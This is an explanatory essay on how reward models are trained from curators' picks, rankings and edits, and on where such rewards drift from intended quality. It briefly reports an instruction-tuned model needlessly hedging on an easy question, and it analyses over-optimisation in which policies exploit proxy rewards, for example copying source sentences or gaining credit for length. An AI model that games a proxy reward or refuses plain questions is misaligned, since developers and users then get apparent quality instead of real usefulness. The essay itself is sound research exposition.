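# Training reward models on expert curators' selections, and where those selections diverge from the intended reward

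## How do curators' selections train a reward model?

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, meant to express how good the response is. Nobody can write a formula for a good story or sound medical advice, so developers of large language models (the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT) fit a reward model to human judgements, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The judges may be non-specialist contractors or curators, meaning editors, professional writers, clinicians and other people with professional standing who select, rank, edit or grade responses.

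The intended reward is what the developers want to reward, whether or not anyone has measured it. The proxy reward is the score they use in training. Developers hire curators in the hope that professional choices will bring the proxy closer to the intended reward.

### The training sequence

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This model produced several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Contractors ranked the responses, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which of two responses a contractor would prefer. In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, answered prompts, and the reward model, rather than a person, scored each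 answer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The economy of the method lies in that last stage. In an earlier OpenAI project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, collected at most 60,000 human labels for a task and ran two million training episodes on the strength of them, or more than thirty machine judgements for every human one. The danger lies in the same place. Training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including kinds of response that no person ever judged. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model:

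R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The fraction compares the response's probability under the current policy π with its probability under the starting model π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from π₀.

Over-optimisation is training against a proxy reward past the point where further gains in the reward lower the quality it is meant to measure. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observed this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* when they optimised a summarising model strongly enough against its reward model.

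### From choices to numbers

A contractor's choice is a fact about two responses, while the policy needs a score for one. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a reward and that only the difference between rewards matters:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward gap. A gap of zero gives a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as the gap grows in B's favour. Equivalently, the gap equals the logarithm of the odds of choosing B. Suppose four editors compare two openings for an article and three choose B. The odds are three to one, so the gap is ln 3, about 1.1.

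Training finds that gap by trial, with a penalty for each judgement equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the chosen option. With three votes for B and one for A, the average penalty per vote is 0.69 at a gap of 0. A gap of 2 lowers it only to 0.63, because the single vote for A then incurs a large penalty. The lowest average is 0.56, at a gap of ln 3 (about 1.1).

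The formula determines only the differences between rewards, so rewards of 0 and 1.1 fit the editors' choices exactly as well as 5 and 6.1, and developers set the zero point by convention. It also treats a three-to-one split among editors who firmly disagree the same as a weak leaning that all four share. In practice, developers seldom have several votes on the same pair. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, for cost reasons, so their reward model had to estimate the odds from regularities across many pairs.

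Training a reward model on curators' selections also assumes that a single number can represent how much a curator prefers an item. Lambert, in his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, objects that people's preferences shift during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be cyclic. If an editor prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards fits all three choices, but the reward model will still assign a reward to each item.

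### What a selection records

Curators can express a judgement in several forms, which carry different information. The information in a pick depends largely on the choice set, meaning the candidates the curator actually looked at, which may be fewer than those available.

| Form | What the curator does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | Takes a response from a pool | The pick beat the rest of the choice set; the order of the rest stays unknown |
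| Pairwise choice | Says which of two responses is better | One preference pair, sometimes with a strength |
| Ranking | Puts several responses in order | A preference pair for every two responses |
| Edit | Changes a response to improve it | A preference pair (new version over old) and the place of the fault |
| Score | Grades one response, say from 1 to 10 | A level on the curator's own scale |
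| Rubric | Writes a list of weighted criteria | A general standard, apart from any single response |

Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four, since a labeler who has already read a long article can judge four summaries for little more effort than two. The Bradley-Terry formula extends to this case: the probability of picking a response is e raised to its reward, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all four. A pick is still only a relative verdict. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, points out, every response on the screen may be wrong, and the chosen one is then merely the least bad. (Large pools add a difficulty of their own, because nobody may have read the losers.)

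Ranking four responses yields six preference pairs, and ranking nine yields thirty-six. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, so thirty-six of them provide much less information than thirty-six independent judgements. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs together as if they were separate judgements, their reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They got better results by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch.

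Ziegler and colleagues first had labelers give scores from 1 to 10, which seem to carry more information than comparisons, but they abandoned the method. Two good labelers would use the scale differently, and the same labeler's standard drifted as the policy changed. When most scores were 7 or 8, a careless worker could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Most developers now train on comparisons. Some also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". According to Lambert, though, the answer is usually reduced to better or worse before training, so a strong preference for B counts the same as a slight one.

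### From contractors to experts

Much of the early work on this method ran into trouble with the judges. Ziegler and colleagues hired labelers through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, to pick the best summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. The trained policy became what the researchers call a "smart copier", copying whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles, but they preferred the first three sentences of the source even more.

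The labelers' instructions partly explain this, because they included a penalty for inaccuracy but none for copying, and copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model, 29 from the copying model were accurate, against 19 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. This does not explain why labelers marked down the human summaries, though, and the researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. Agreement rates on Reddit posts also weakly suggest that the labelers shared a standard different from the researchers'. Two labelers chose the same summary out of four 46% of the time, compared with 38% for a labeler and a researcher, 61% for two researchers, and 25% expected by chance. The margins of error on the 46% and 38% figures nearly touch.

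Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising labelers much more closely. They paid labelers to train on a shared set of comparisons and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours, showed labelers their disagreements with others, and dismissed the weakest. Before comparing two summaries, a labeler had to write down what each seemed to mean without seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post would miss. Labelers now agreed with researchers on 77% of a test set of two-way comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

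By 2022 Ouyang and colleagues were screening contractors before hiring them. They chose about 40, using a test of how well applicants recognised and handled sensitive material and how often they agreed with the researchers. The screening did not clearly make judgements more consistent, since unscreened contractors agreed with each other slightly more often (77%) than screened ones did (73%). The test also did not assess professional knowledge, and the researchers generally told contractors to skip items that called for expertise they lacked. That was sensible, but it gave the reward model little guidance on the prompts where a clinician's or lawyer's judgement would have helped most.

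Developers also turned to experts because models had caught up with non-expert raters. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), a survey of automatic scoring, reports that reward models already outperform these raters in many cases, so only annotation of the highest quality can improve them further. It also cites evidence that reinforcement learning can leave a policy with errors that people find harder to spot. Untrained raters' judgments are then misleading, because they reward those errors.

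The case for using expert labelers is not clear-cut. When Stiennon and colleagues removed the labelers who agreed with them least, the reward model did not improve, and throwing out low-confidence labels made it worse. For ordinary summaries, a noisy label was better than none. Any careful reader can judge a summary, so this result may not carry over to cancer diagnoses or short stories, but it does mean that the extra cost of expert labels has to be justified against collecting more labels from non-experts.

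It is hard to establish how widely laboratories train reward models on expert curators' selections. Lambert, whose account runs to 2026, says that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, but these workforces include full-time annotators as well as specialists. A small contract costs around $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and buyers often discard much of the early material. People also write prompts and work on tasks at the edge of what models can do. Other models supply some of the preference judgements, but nobody outside the companies knows what share. Some developers have experts' standards written out as rubrics. Gehrmann notes that Google credits rubric-based scoring, alongside learned reward models, in the training of Gemini 2.5. Specialists' labels may not count for more than anyone else's. *REALM* (2026) reports that in a related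 practice, fine-tuning on labelled examples, most pipelines settle disagreements by majority vote and discard the record of who gave each label.

### Where the reward can diverge

A reward built from curators' selections can part from the intended reward at three points.

Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted 72% of choices by the contractors who supplied their training data and 70% of choices by other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so the models had little room to do better. However, overall accuracy can hide a consistent bias. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits to improve summaries, then checked whether their larger reward model scored the edited version higher. It did so 83% of the time, almost matching a fresh set of human judges at 84%. When the edits made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred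 the edited version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for the human judges, so a policy trained against that model is rewarded for length.

An expert's picks can differ from their considered judgement because people choose quickly, get tired or take shortcuts. Stiennon and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers, the authorities on their own summarisation task, agreed with each other only 73% of the time when working alone, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of that rise may be deference to whoever argued best, but it suggests that the researchers would have changed a fair number of their solitary choices on a second look. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random mistakes. For example, taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. But more labels don't help when everyone takes the same shortcut, as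 Ziegler's labelers apparently did.

A judge can choose carefully and still apply a different standard from the one the developers intended. The contractors who labelled data for Ouyang and colleagues had to guess what the writer of each prompt wanted, without knowing where the response would appear. The researchers also asked them to reward humility about uncertain matters, and suspect that this is why the finished model hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The instructions also changed between training and evaluation. Contractors labelling the training data were told to put helpfulness to the user first, while those doing the final evaluation were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers cared most about those. A contractor who followed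 the training instructions perfectly, however well qualified, would therefore have taught the model different priorities from the ones its developers wanted.

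## What can be inferred from a pick?

An editor reads four openings for an article and takes one. With r_i for the reward of response i, the Bradley-Terry formula for a pick from several responses is

P(pick i) = exp(r_i) / Σ exp(r_j), summing over every response j in the choice set

where exp(r) is e raised to the power r. Suppose the four openings have rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 2.72, 1.65, 1 and 1, which add up to 6.37, so the editor picks the openings about 43%, 26%, 16% and 16% of the time. The best opening is the likeliest pick, and yet the editor passes it over more often than not. One pick is weak evidence, and a reward model needs a great many.

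*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives one account of where the formula comes from. Each response has a base reward that everyone shares. Each chooser adds a private random bonus to every response and takes the one with the highest total. If the bonuses follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the formula gives the exact share of choosers who take each response. On this reading, the 16% who take the third opening like it better and have made no mistake. But someone who sees only the picks can't tell whether choosers differ in taste or weren't paying attention.

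A full ranking is a series of picks. The editor picks the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on, and the probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these picks (about 10% for the four openings in order of reward, with the tied pair in one particular order). An editor who picks only the best opening supplies only the first factor of this product. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares fitting the full product directly with splitting each ranking into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did. It proves that, for a simple class of reward models, both methods converge on the true rewards, but the direct fit gives less variable estimates when there is plenty of data. Lambert notes that the developers of the early Starling models used the direct fit.

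### What the rewards leave open

As with pairs, picks determine only the differences between rewards. The zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt, because editors never choose between answers to different prompts. Four dull openings and four excellent ones can produce the same pattern of choices, so the best dull opening may receive the same reward as the best excellent one.

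How much this unknown constant matters depends on how the reward is used. During reinforcement learning, the policy's responses to one prompt compete only with each other, so adding a constant to all of their scores changes nothing. The constant matters a good deal if developers use the reward as a threshold, for instance to decide which responses are good enough to keep. It also matters when two pools answer the same prompt but share no responses, because the picks don't determine how scores in one pool compare with scores in the other. A neural reward model scores every response with the same parameters, so if clichés lose in one pool, it may also score them lower in another. This helps somewhat, but it depends on how the model generalises, and the picks don't guarantee it.

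The formula also assumes that the odds between two responses stay the same whatever else is on offer, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a guess at someone's favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat" are equally popular, each has a probability of one half. If "feline" is added as a synonym for "cat", the formula gives each word one third, even though the share of people who prefer dogs has not changed.

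Similar options can split the vote and reverse a reward. Xu and colleagues took the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize and used short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4. When each choice set held one of each and a large majority preferred the fuller answer, the reward model scored fuller answers higher. When each set held one short answer and three fuller ones, it could score the short ones higher, even though a large majority still preferred a fuller answer. If 70% of annotators want a full answer, the three full answers get about 23% of the vote each and the short one wins with 30%. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which the trained policy almost always gave the majority's favourite of two options, but switched almost entirely to the loser when a third option was added. An editor's pool of drafts from one language model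 is likely to contain many near-copies, so developers would do well to remove these before the editor sees them. According to Xu and colleagues, pairwise comparisons suffer less from the problem.

### Unpicked is not rejected

Four openings fit on one screen, but many pools are far larger, such as the reader comments from which New York Times editors choose a few to highlight. The record then contains a few picks and many unpicked items. The obvious shortcut is to train a classifier with the picks as good examples and the rest as bad ones.

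Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, faced this problem in molecular biology. Biologists had built a database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes, but nobody keeps a list of proteins that are not involved. Elkan and Noto took 2,453 records from that database and 4,906 others from a general one. Earlier manual checks had shown that 348 of the 4,906, about 7%, also belonged in the specialised database. A classifier trained with every record from the general database labelled as negative would have learned from 348 wrong labels.

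Their correction needs two quantities. Let g(x) be the probability that someone picks item x, which an ordinary classifier can estimate from the record, and let f(x) be the probability that x is good, which is what the developers want. Suppose that nobody ever picks a bad item, and that every good item has the same chance c of being picked. Then g(x) = c × f(x), and so

f(x) = g(x) / c

If an editor picks a quarter of the good responses and the classifier gives a new response a 10% chance of being picked, the response has a 40% chance of being good. To estimate c, the share of good responses that get picked, the developers hold back some picks from training and average the classifier's output over them. A pick is certainly good under these assumptions, so its chance of being picked should be c. Elkan and Noto tried this on artificial data with 500 good points and 1,000 bad ones, labelling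 20% of the good points. They estimated c at 0.1928 from only 20 held-back examples.

They also offer a version that changes the training data. Each unpicked response enters twice, once as a good example and once as a bad one, with weights that add up to one. For the response above, the weights are one third good and two thirds bad. (It falls from 40% to a third because the editor did not, in fact, pick it.)

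Under these assumptions, treating unpicked responses as bad lowers every score by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, so a developer who only wants to rank responses can do it safely. Elkan and Noto call the crucial assumption "selected completely at random", and it is doubtful for curators, who are paid to discriminate. An editor who must pick something from every pool will also sometimes pick a bad response, which breaks the other assumption. And if developers collect the winners from one place, such as a prize archive, and the unpicked pieces from another, they can no longer use the method to estimate what share of the whole is good.

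### When nobody reads the good ones

Suppose a pool of 100 responses contains 20 good ones, spread evenly. The editor reads only the first 50, finds 10 good responses there, and picks 5.

| | First 50 | Last 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses | 10 (20%) | 10 (20%) |
| Picks | 5 (10%) | 0 (0%) |
| Estimated share good, after dividing by c = 0.25 | 40% | 0% |

A model that treats the other 95 as bad has 15 wrong labels. Five belong to good responses that the editor read and passed over, and ten to good responses that the editor never saw. The two halves are equally good, but the editor picked 10% of the early responses and none of the late ones, so the model learns to reward being early. The Elkan-Noto correction widens this gap. Even if the developers somehow know that the editor picked exactly a quarter of the good responses, dividing by 0.25 gives an estimate for the first half that is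 double the true share of good responses, and leaves the estimate for the second half at zero.

A reward model reads a response's text but usually isn't given its position in the queue. It can still learn an editor's bias toward earlier responses whenever position correlates with something visible in the text. If the software sorted the pool by length, the model will reward whichever lengths came first. If the software sorted by an older reward model's scores, the editor's picks will partly reproduce that model's rankings but be treated as expert judgments, and training repeatedly on such picks could compound the error.

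Statisticians describe this with a propensity score, the probability that a good item gets a label given its features. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, gives the example of search advertisements, whose position affects whether people click on them. Developers who know how the propensity varies can use this to train an unbiased classifier. In the simplest case, a pick with a propensity of one in five counts five times. But weighting can't correct for the absence of the last 50 responses in the earlier example, because their propensity is zero and there are no picks to weight. If selection depends on something that nobody recorded, *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) concludes that modelling becomes impossible.

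Some bias would remain even if the editor read everything. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that labelled items are often the more obviously good ones. An editor will notice a striking first line sooner than a well-built argument, so the picks will over-represent striking first lines. However, they found that allowing for a possible selection bias improved their classifiers even when they did not know how the selection worked.

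Zhu and colleagues proved that a policy trained on straightforward reward estimates can fail where data are thin. They recommend pessimism, which means marking down kinds of response that the data barely cover. This stops the policy from favoring responses whose reward was overestimated by chance, but it would also mark down good responses that the editor never reached.

### Modelling the chooser

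All these difficulties concern the gap between what the editor did and what the developers assume the editor did. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a common way of describing it. They treat every kind of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, and ask what the options were and what each would have meant for the system's behaviour. A pairwise comparison has two options, both on the screen. When someone switches off a robot, the alternative was to let it carry on, so the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do had a low reward. The probability of a choice follows the formula for picks with one addition:

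P(pick i) = exp(β r_i) / Σ exp(β r_j)

β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. With the four openings from before, a β of 3 means the editor picks the best one 76% of the time. At 0.2 the figure is 28%, hardly better than drawing lots. Only the product of β and r affects the picks, so a careful editor who sees small differences looks the same as a careless one who sees large differences.

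In this description, the hard cases are those with implicit options. Jeon and colleagues warn that developers may guess an implicit set wrongly and so infer a worse reward. An editor who is given a list of 100 responses but reads only 50 is really choosing among those 50, even though the list makes the options look explicit.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies the mistake of inferring people's preferences from their choices while being wrong about which options they considered. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, fuller packet in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that people like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

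They then simulated people and robots in small navigation grids and measured regret, the true reward lost because the robot had assumed the wrong set of options. The median regret was zero. The averages varied widely with the kind of mistake:

- The robot assumed too many options, but the person had considered the best one: −0.04, a slight gain.
- The robot assumed too many options, and the person had never considered the best one: 0.23.
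- The person had missed the best option and had also considered options unknown to the robot: 2.06, with a worst case of nearly 25.

In the last situation, the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list, and the robot then infers the opposite of what the person wants. The editor with 100 responses is in one of the milder situations, depending on which half holds the best response. The dangerous situation would arise only if the editor also considered drafts missing from the record, perhaps because somebody deleted them. This is only partly reassuring, because Freedman and colleagues chose most of their option sets at random, and editors don't skip responses at random. When the simulated person had a systematic blind spot and considered only routes that ended at the goal, regret was 0.67, about three times the average for the comparable random mistake.

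Reward learning does not always need a perfect model of the chooser. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that, when the possible actions are continuous, a person whose behaviour differs only minutely from the assumed model can still lead the learner to a very wrong reward. Their proof places the differences on exactly the actions the learner observed, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Under a smoothness condition, they show that the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average mismatch between real and assumed behaviour. The condition roughly requires that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a chocolate-lover switch to vanilla. They also modelled human behaviour in a spacecraft-landing game from ten people's attempts, which tended to crash because the players misjudged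 gravity. The inferred reward improved steadily as the learner's assumptions were moved closer to that behaviour.

*Human irrationality* (2021), however, found that large mistakes about how people choose can matter a lot. In its experiments, a learner that treated every chooser as the standard noisy kind inferred rewards far less accurately than one that knew about the chooser's irrationalities. For example, a short-sighted person who considers only nearby rewards may take a small one close by over a larger one further off. A learner that doesn't know the person is short-sighted wrongly concludes that the distant reward is not much better. An editor who stops reading at the fiftieth response creates much the same problem, which can be handled by finding out where the editor stopped.

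These results come from demonstrations of behaviour in toy tasks, so I would not apply the numbers to editors. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a single correct reward, whereas curators' picks are compatible with more than one. Still, it seems that a roughly correct account of how curators choose helps in inferring the reward, and that a wrong account of what they saw can cause large errors.

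### Differing expertise

A single β for everyone is also wrong when the choosers are specialists. A cardiologist may almost always be right about chest pain but be little better than a layperson on rashes. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on the teacher and the question. They simulated four teachers, each reliable in a different region of the task, and trained agents on the teachers' comparisons.

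In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, choosing a teacher at random for each question gave an average final reward of 396, while always asking the most expert teacher gave 756. In a walking task, the averages were 259 and 890. Each average comes from only five runs, and the pole-balancing scores varied greatly between runs, so the walking result is more reliable.

Some comparisons fell outside every specialist's expertise because they paired situations from two specialists' areas. In the walking task, choosing pairs of similar situations raised the reward slightly, to 950. In pole-balancing it lowered the reward to 580, possibly because the agent learned little from similar pairs. A mixture of similar pairs and pairs for which the learner's predictions were uncertain did well on both tasks. For curators, this suggests asking a cardiologist to compare two answers about chest pain and avoiding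 comparisons that need both a cardiologist and a dermatologist.

Each teacher's β was known in the simulation, but a real person's β cannot be observed directly. Developers would have to estimate it, perhaps from how consistently someone answers similar questions, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman report that their preliminary attempts to do so were challenging. The simulated teachers also shared one true reward and differed only in how reliably they perceived it. Two editors with settled but opposite views on long sentences would both have a high β, so weighting them by reliability could not resolve their disagreement.

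### What to record

Most of the remedies are easy to adopt before collection starts but hard to apply to an old archive. The most important is to log the choice set: which responses appeared on the screen, in what order, and which ones the curator opened. Developers can then leave unread responses out of the comparison. In the example above, this cuts the wrong labels from 15 among 95 unpicked responses to 5 among 45. Freedman and colleagues also suggest checking the choice set with the person when a choice looks odd, for example by asking "Did you see this one?"

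Shuffling the order for each curator helps even when nobody logs which responses the curator reads. If a curator reads a random half of the pool and picks half of the good responses they read, every good response has the same 25% chance of being picked, regardless of its position in the original list. This restores the condition Elkan and Noto's method requires, at least with respect to position. Small pools are even better, because a curator can read every response in a pool of four.

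A "none of these" button supplies the missing zero point. It acts as an extra option whose reward is the curator's bar for acceptable work. If that bar is set at 0 and the openings are worth 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the editor presses the button about 14% of the time. If each opening is worth 3 less, the editor's preferences among them stay the same, but the button gets 76% of the choices, which distinguishes the bad pool from the good one. This relies on the editor keeping the same bar from one prompt to the next, which may not happen, since the standards of Ziegler's labelers drifted as the policy changed. Including a few familiar responses in later pools for the same prompt would help to detect drift, and would link pools that otherwise have nothing in common.

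Recording who made each pick lets developers estimate reliability by person and subject. Recording why they made it helps distinguish an excellent pick from the best of a poor lot, and the feature that mattered from an accidental one. However, people can invent a respectable explanation for a hasty choice. Lambert also observes that written critiques provide more information than a bare label, but are harder to collect and little used in practice.

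## What do newspaper editors' picks reward?

The New York Times opens some of its articles to readers' comments, and its moderators, who are trained journalists, highlight a few of these as "NYT Picks". These picks form a large public record of professional selection. Unread candidates are less of a problem than in most such records, because a moderator reads every comment before publication, but a comment left unpicked was not necessarily rejected. In an example from *Supporting Comment Moderators in Identifying High Quality Online News Comments* (Park, Sachar and colleagues, 2016), readers sent 6,367 comments on a 2013 opinion article by Vladimir Putin, of which the moderators published 4,447 and picked 85.

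In the studies below, researchers built classifiers that estimate whether a comment is a pick or belongs to some other group. None of them used the picks to train a language model. Like a reward model, a classifier scores a text and gives higher scores for features that go with being chosen. The studies therefore indicate what a reward model trained on picks would probably learn to reward, but they can't show how training a policy against that reward would change its writing.

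### Picks, popular comments and ignored comments

He, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Making the Pick*, collected 1,200,977 comments on 80,524 New York Times articles from 2019. They kept only the 5,488 articles on which editors had picked at least one comment. These articles had 615,087 comments, of which 19,727 (3.2%) were picks. The filter is reasonable, because editors may never have looked for picks on the other articles. But it also removes any article where an editor looked and found nothing worth highlighting, so the remaining data reveal little about the editors' minimum standard.

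The researchers sorted the other comments by how readers had reacted. They counted 160,227 as popular, with at least ten recommendations or three replies, and 62,271 as ignored, with no recommendations or replies. The remaining 372,862 fell in between.

| Share of comments with this feature | Picks | Popular | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90 words | 47.7% | 31.4% | 19.9% |
| Close to the article's subject (similarity of 0.67 or more) | 50.7% | 40.1% | 35.6% |
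| Strongly positive (sentiment of 0.9 or more) | 15.5% | 10.2% | 6.3% |
| Strongly negative (sentiment of −0.9 or less) | 11.0% | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Toxic (toxicity of 0.5 or more) | 1.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

Software produced all these measurements. Sentiment runs from −1 to 1 and toxicity from 0 to 1. Similarity compares numerical representations of the comment and the article's summary.

He and colleagues describe picks as positive in sentiment, but picks are also more often strongly negative than other comments. Editors seem to avoid neutral comments rather than negative ones. Length may explain part of this, because longer comments have room for more emotional words.

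The toxicity gap is small in absolute terms, since moderators had already removed the abusive comments. Popular comments reach a toxicity of 0.8 about eight times as often as picks do, but this ratio is unreliable because the figure for picks, 0.005%, represents one comment. Engaging News Project's *10 things we learned by analyzing 9 million comments* supports the general pattern. It reports that profane comments are less likely to become picks, while partisan and uncivil terms are associated with more reader recommendations.

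*The Editor's Eye* (2015) found a robust link between relevance and selection in 331,785 New York Times comments. Developers would probably want to reward relevance too, but the editors' preference for it may be specific to the Times. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (2024) examined editors' picks in another news forum and found no significant link between selection and similarity to the article.

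Readers' reactions are also an imperfect comparison. The newspaper displays picks prominently, which brings them more recommendations, and editors may notice comments that readers have already recommended. Because He and colleagues had no record of when editors picked a comment or when readers recommended it, they could not separate the two effects.

### How much of a pick is length?

The odds that a pick has at least 90 words are 0.477 to 0.523, or 0.91. For a popular comment they are 0.314 to 0.686, or 0.46. The first figure is about twice the second, and the natural logarithm of their ratio, 0.69, is the weight a classifier would learn if its only input were whether a comment reached 90 words.

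A reward model trained on preference pairs would arrive at the same number. Suppose each pair contains a random pick and a random popular comment, with the pick labeled as better. In 33% of pairs only the pick has 90 words or more, and in 16% only the popular comment does. The rest provide no information about the effect of reaching 90 words, because either both comments reach it or neither does. When only one comment reaches 90 words, it is the pick two times out of three, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward 0.69 higher. The model would add this bonus to any text that reached 90 words, including a good 60-word comment with 30 words of padding.

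Length alone also separates picks from popular comments almost as well as a more elaborate classifier. He and colleagues computed 118 features for each comment, most of them the share of words in a category such as swearing, family or politics. They trained classifiers to tell picks from popular comments, using equal numbers of each. Average accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Based on the paper's length figures, a rule that calls every comment of 60 words or more a pick would be right about 60% of the time. Emojis and filler words such as "um" counted most heavily against a comment, but neither effect was statistically significant. Among the twenty largest effects, the paper reports significance for only four: "we" words counted in a comment's favour, and swearing, sexual words and references to ethnicity counted against it.

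Editors may be right about length. *Picking the NYT Picks* (Diakopoulos, 2015) gathered twelve criteria from earlier research on how journalists select readers' contributions, then tested eight of them on 250 picks and 250 other comments. Three crowd workers rated each comment from 1 to 5 on each criterion. Picks scored higher on six, including argument quality, personal experience and readability. The gaps ranged from 0.29 points for being critical to 0.57 for thoughtfulness. The workers did not agree well with one another, so the averages are more trustworthy than the individual ratings. Still, untrained readers could see in the picks much of what journalists say they look for.

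Picks were longer than other comments, averaging 127 words against 82, which is the opposite of what a ninth criterion, brevity, would predict. Editors of letters pages prefer short letters because print space is limited. Diakopoulos suggests that longer comments may give people more room to make a thoughtful argument. If so, the editors are rewarding thoughtful arguments, which tend to be longer. Training a model only on their choices can't separate the effect of argument quality from that of length unless the data include long comments with poor arguments and short ones with good arguments.

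Reading difficulty raises a similar problem. Diakopoulos measured readability with a formula that estimates the years of schooling a text requires, and picks scored 26.9 years, compared with 20.7 for other comments. When Park and colleagues showed moderators a ranking based on the same formula, several said it did not match their idea of readable writing. One pointed out that bad comments sometimes use sophisticated but meaningless language. A reward model could easily learn to favour such language from picks that editors chose for their substance.

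### How well can a classifier recognise a pick?

He and colleagues also trained classifiers on a numerical representation of each comment's full text. They report macro-F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of comments labelled as picks that really are picks) with recall (the share of picks that the classifier finds), and macro-F1 averages the F1 for picks and the F1 for non-picks. The best classifier scored 0.75 across the ten largest news sections, and classifiers for single sections scored up to 0.86.

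These scores come from an easier task than the 63.2% does, because the classifier had to tell picks from ignored comments, many of which are very short. Labelling every comment of 50 words or more as a pick would give a macro-F1 of about 0.68. Giving the classifiers each comment's length as well as its text helped some of them but slightly hurt the best one, which may have been able to infer length from the text.

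The Upshot, a section that uses data to explain politics, has the top score, 0.86. The published percentages imply that it had only 134 picks. The researchers tried seven algorithms and five sets of features and reported the best combination, so the score will partly reflect luck with so few comments.

These tests all used equal numbers of picks and other comments, but real picks are rare. A classifier that gets 75% of picks and 75% of other comments right would label about 164,000 of the full 615,087 comments as picks, and only one in eleven of those would be real. Park and colleagues had this problem when they tested their classifier on 94 picks and 1,574 other comments. Its recall was 0.60, but its precision was only 0.13. (In their small sample, length counted slightly against a comment once the classifier had taken other features into account.) Some of the comments wrongly labeled as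 picks will be good ones that editors didn't pick.

Kolhatkar and Taboada (2017), in *Using New York Times Picks to Identify Constructive Comments*, report a higher F1 of 0.84. To train a classifier to find comments that contribute something to a discussion, they used 15,079 picks as good examples and 15,950 Yahoo News comments, from threads that annotators had judged unconstructive, as bad ones. This avoids treating unpicked Times comments as bad, but because the good and bad examples came from different websites, a classifier could do well in training by learning to tell the Times from Yahoo.

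The researchers partly guarded against this by testing on a third site, the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail. Crowd workers labelled 1,121 of its comments as constructive or not, and the 0.84 comes from that test. Differences in topic or house style between the Times and Yahoo would help little there, but length helps distinguish good comments from bad on all three sites. The good examples averaged 132 words in training and 100 in the test, while the bad ones averaged 47 and 24. A classifier using only length features, such as the number of words and sentences, scored 0.79.

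The best classifier used different features: signs of argument, such as the word "therefore", readability, personal experience, and the number of named people, places and institutions. But longer comments contain more names and connecting words, so length may still have contributed indirectly.

Kolhatkar and Taboada also trained a neural network on Yahoo comments alone, using comments from constructive threads as the good examples. Its F1 was 0.71, compared with 0.81 for a similar network trained on picks. They conclude that picks make better examples. They may be right, but the Yahoo labels apply to whole threads, and a constructive thread can contain poor comments. A more convincing test would compare picks with individually judged Times comments of similar length.

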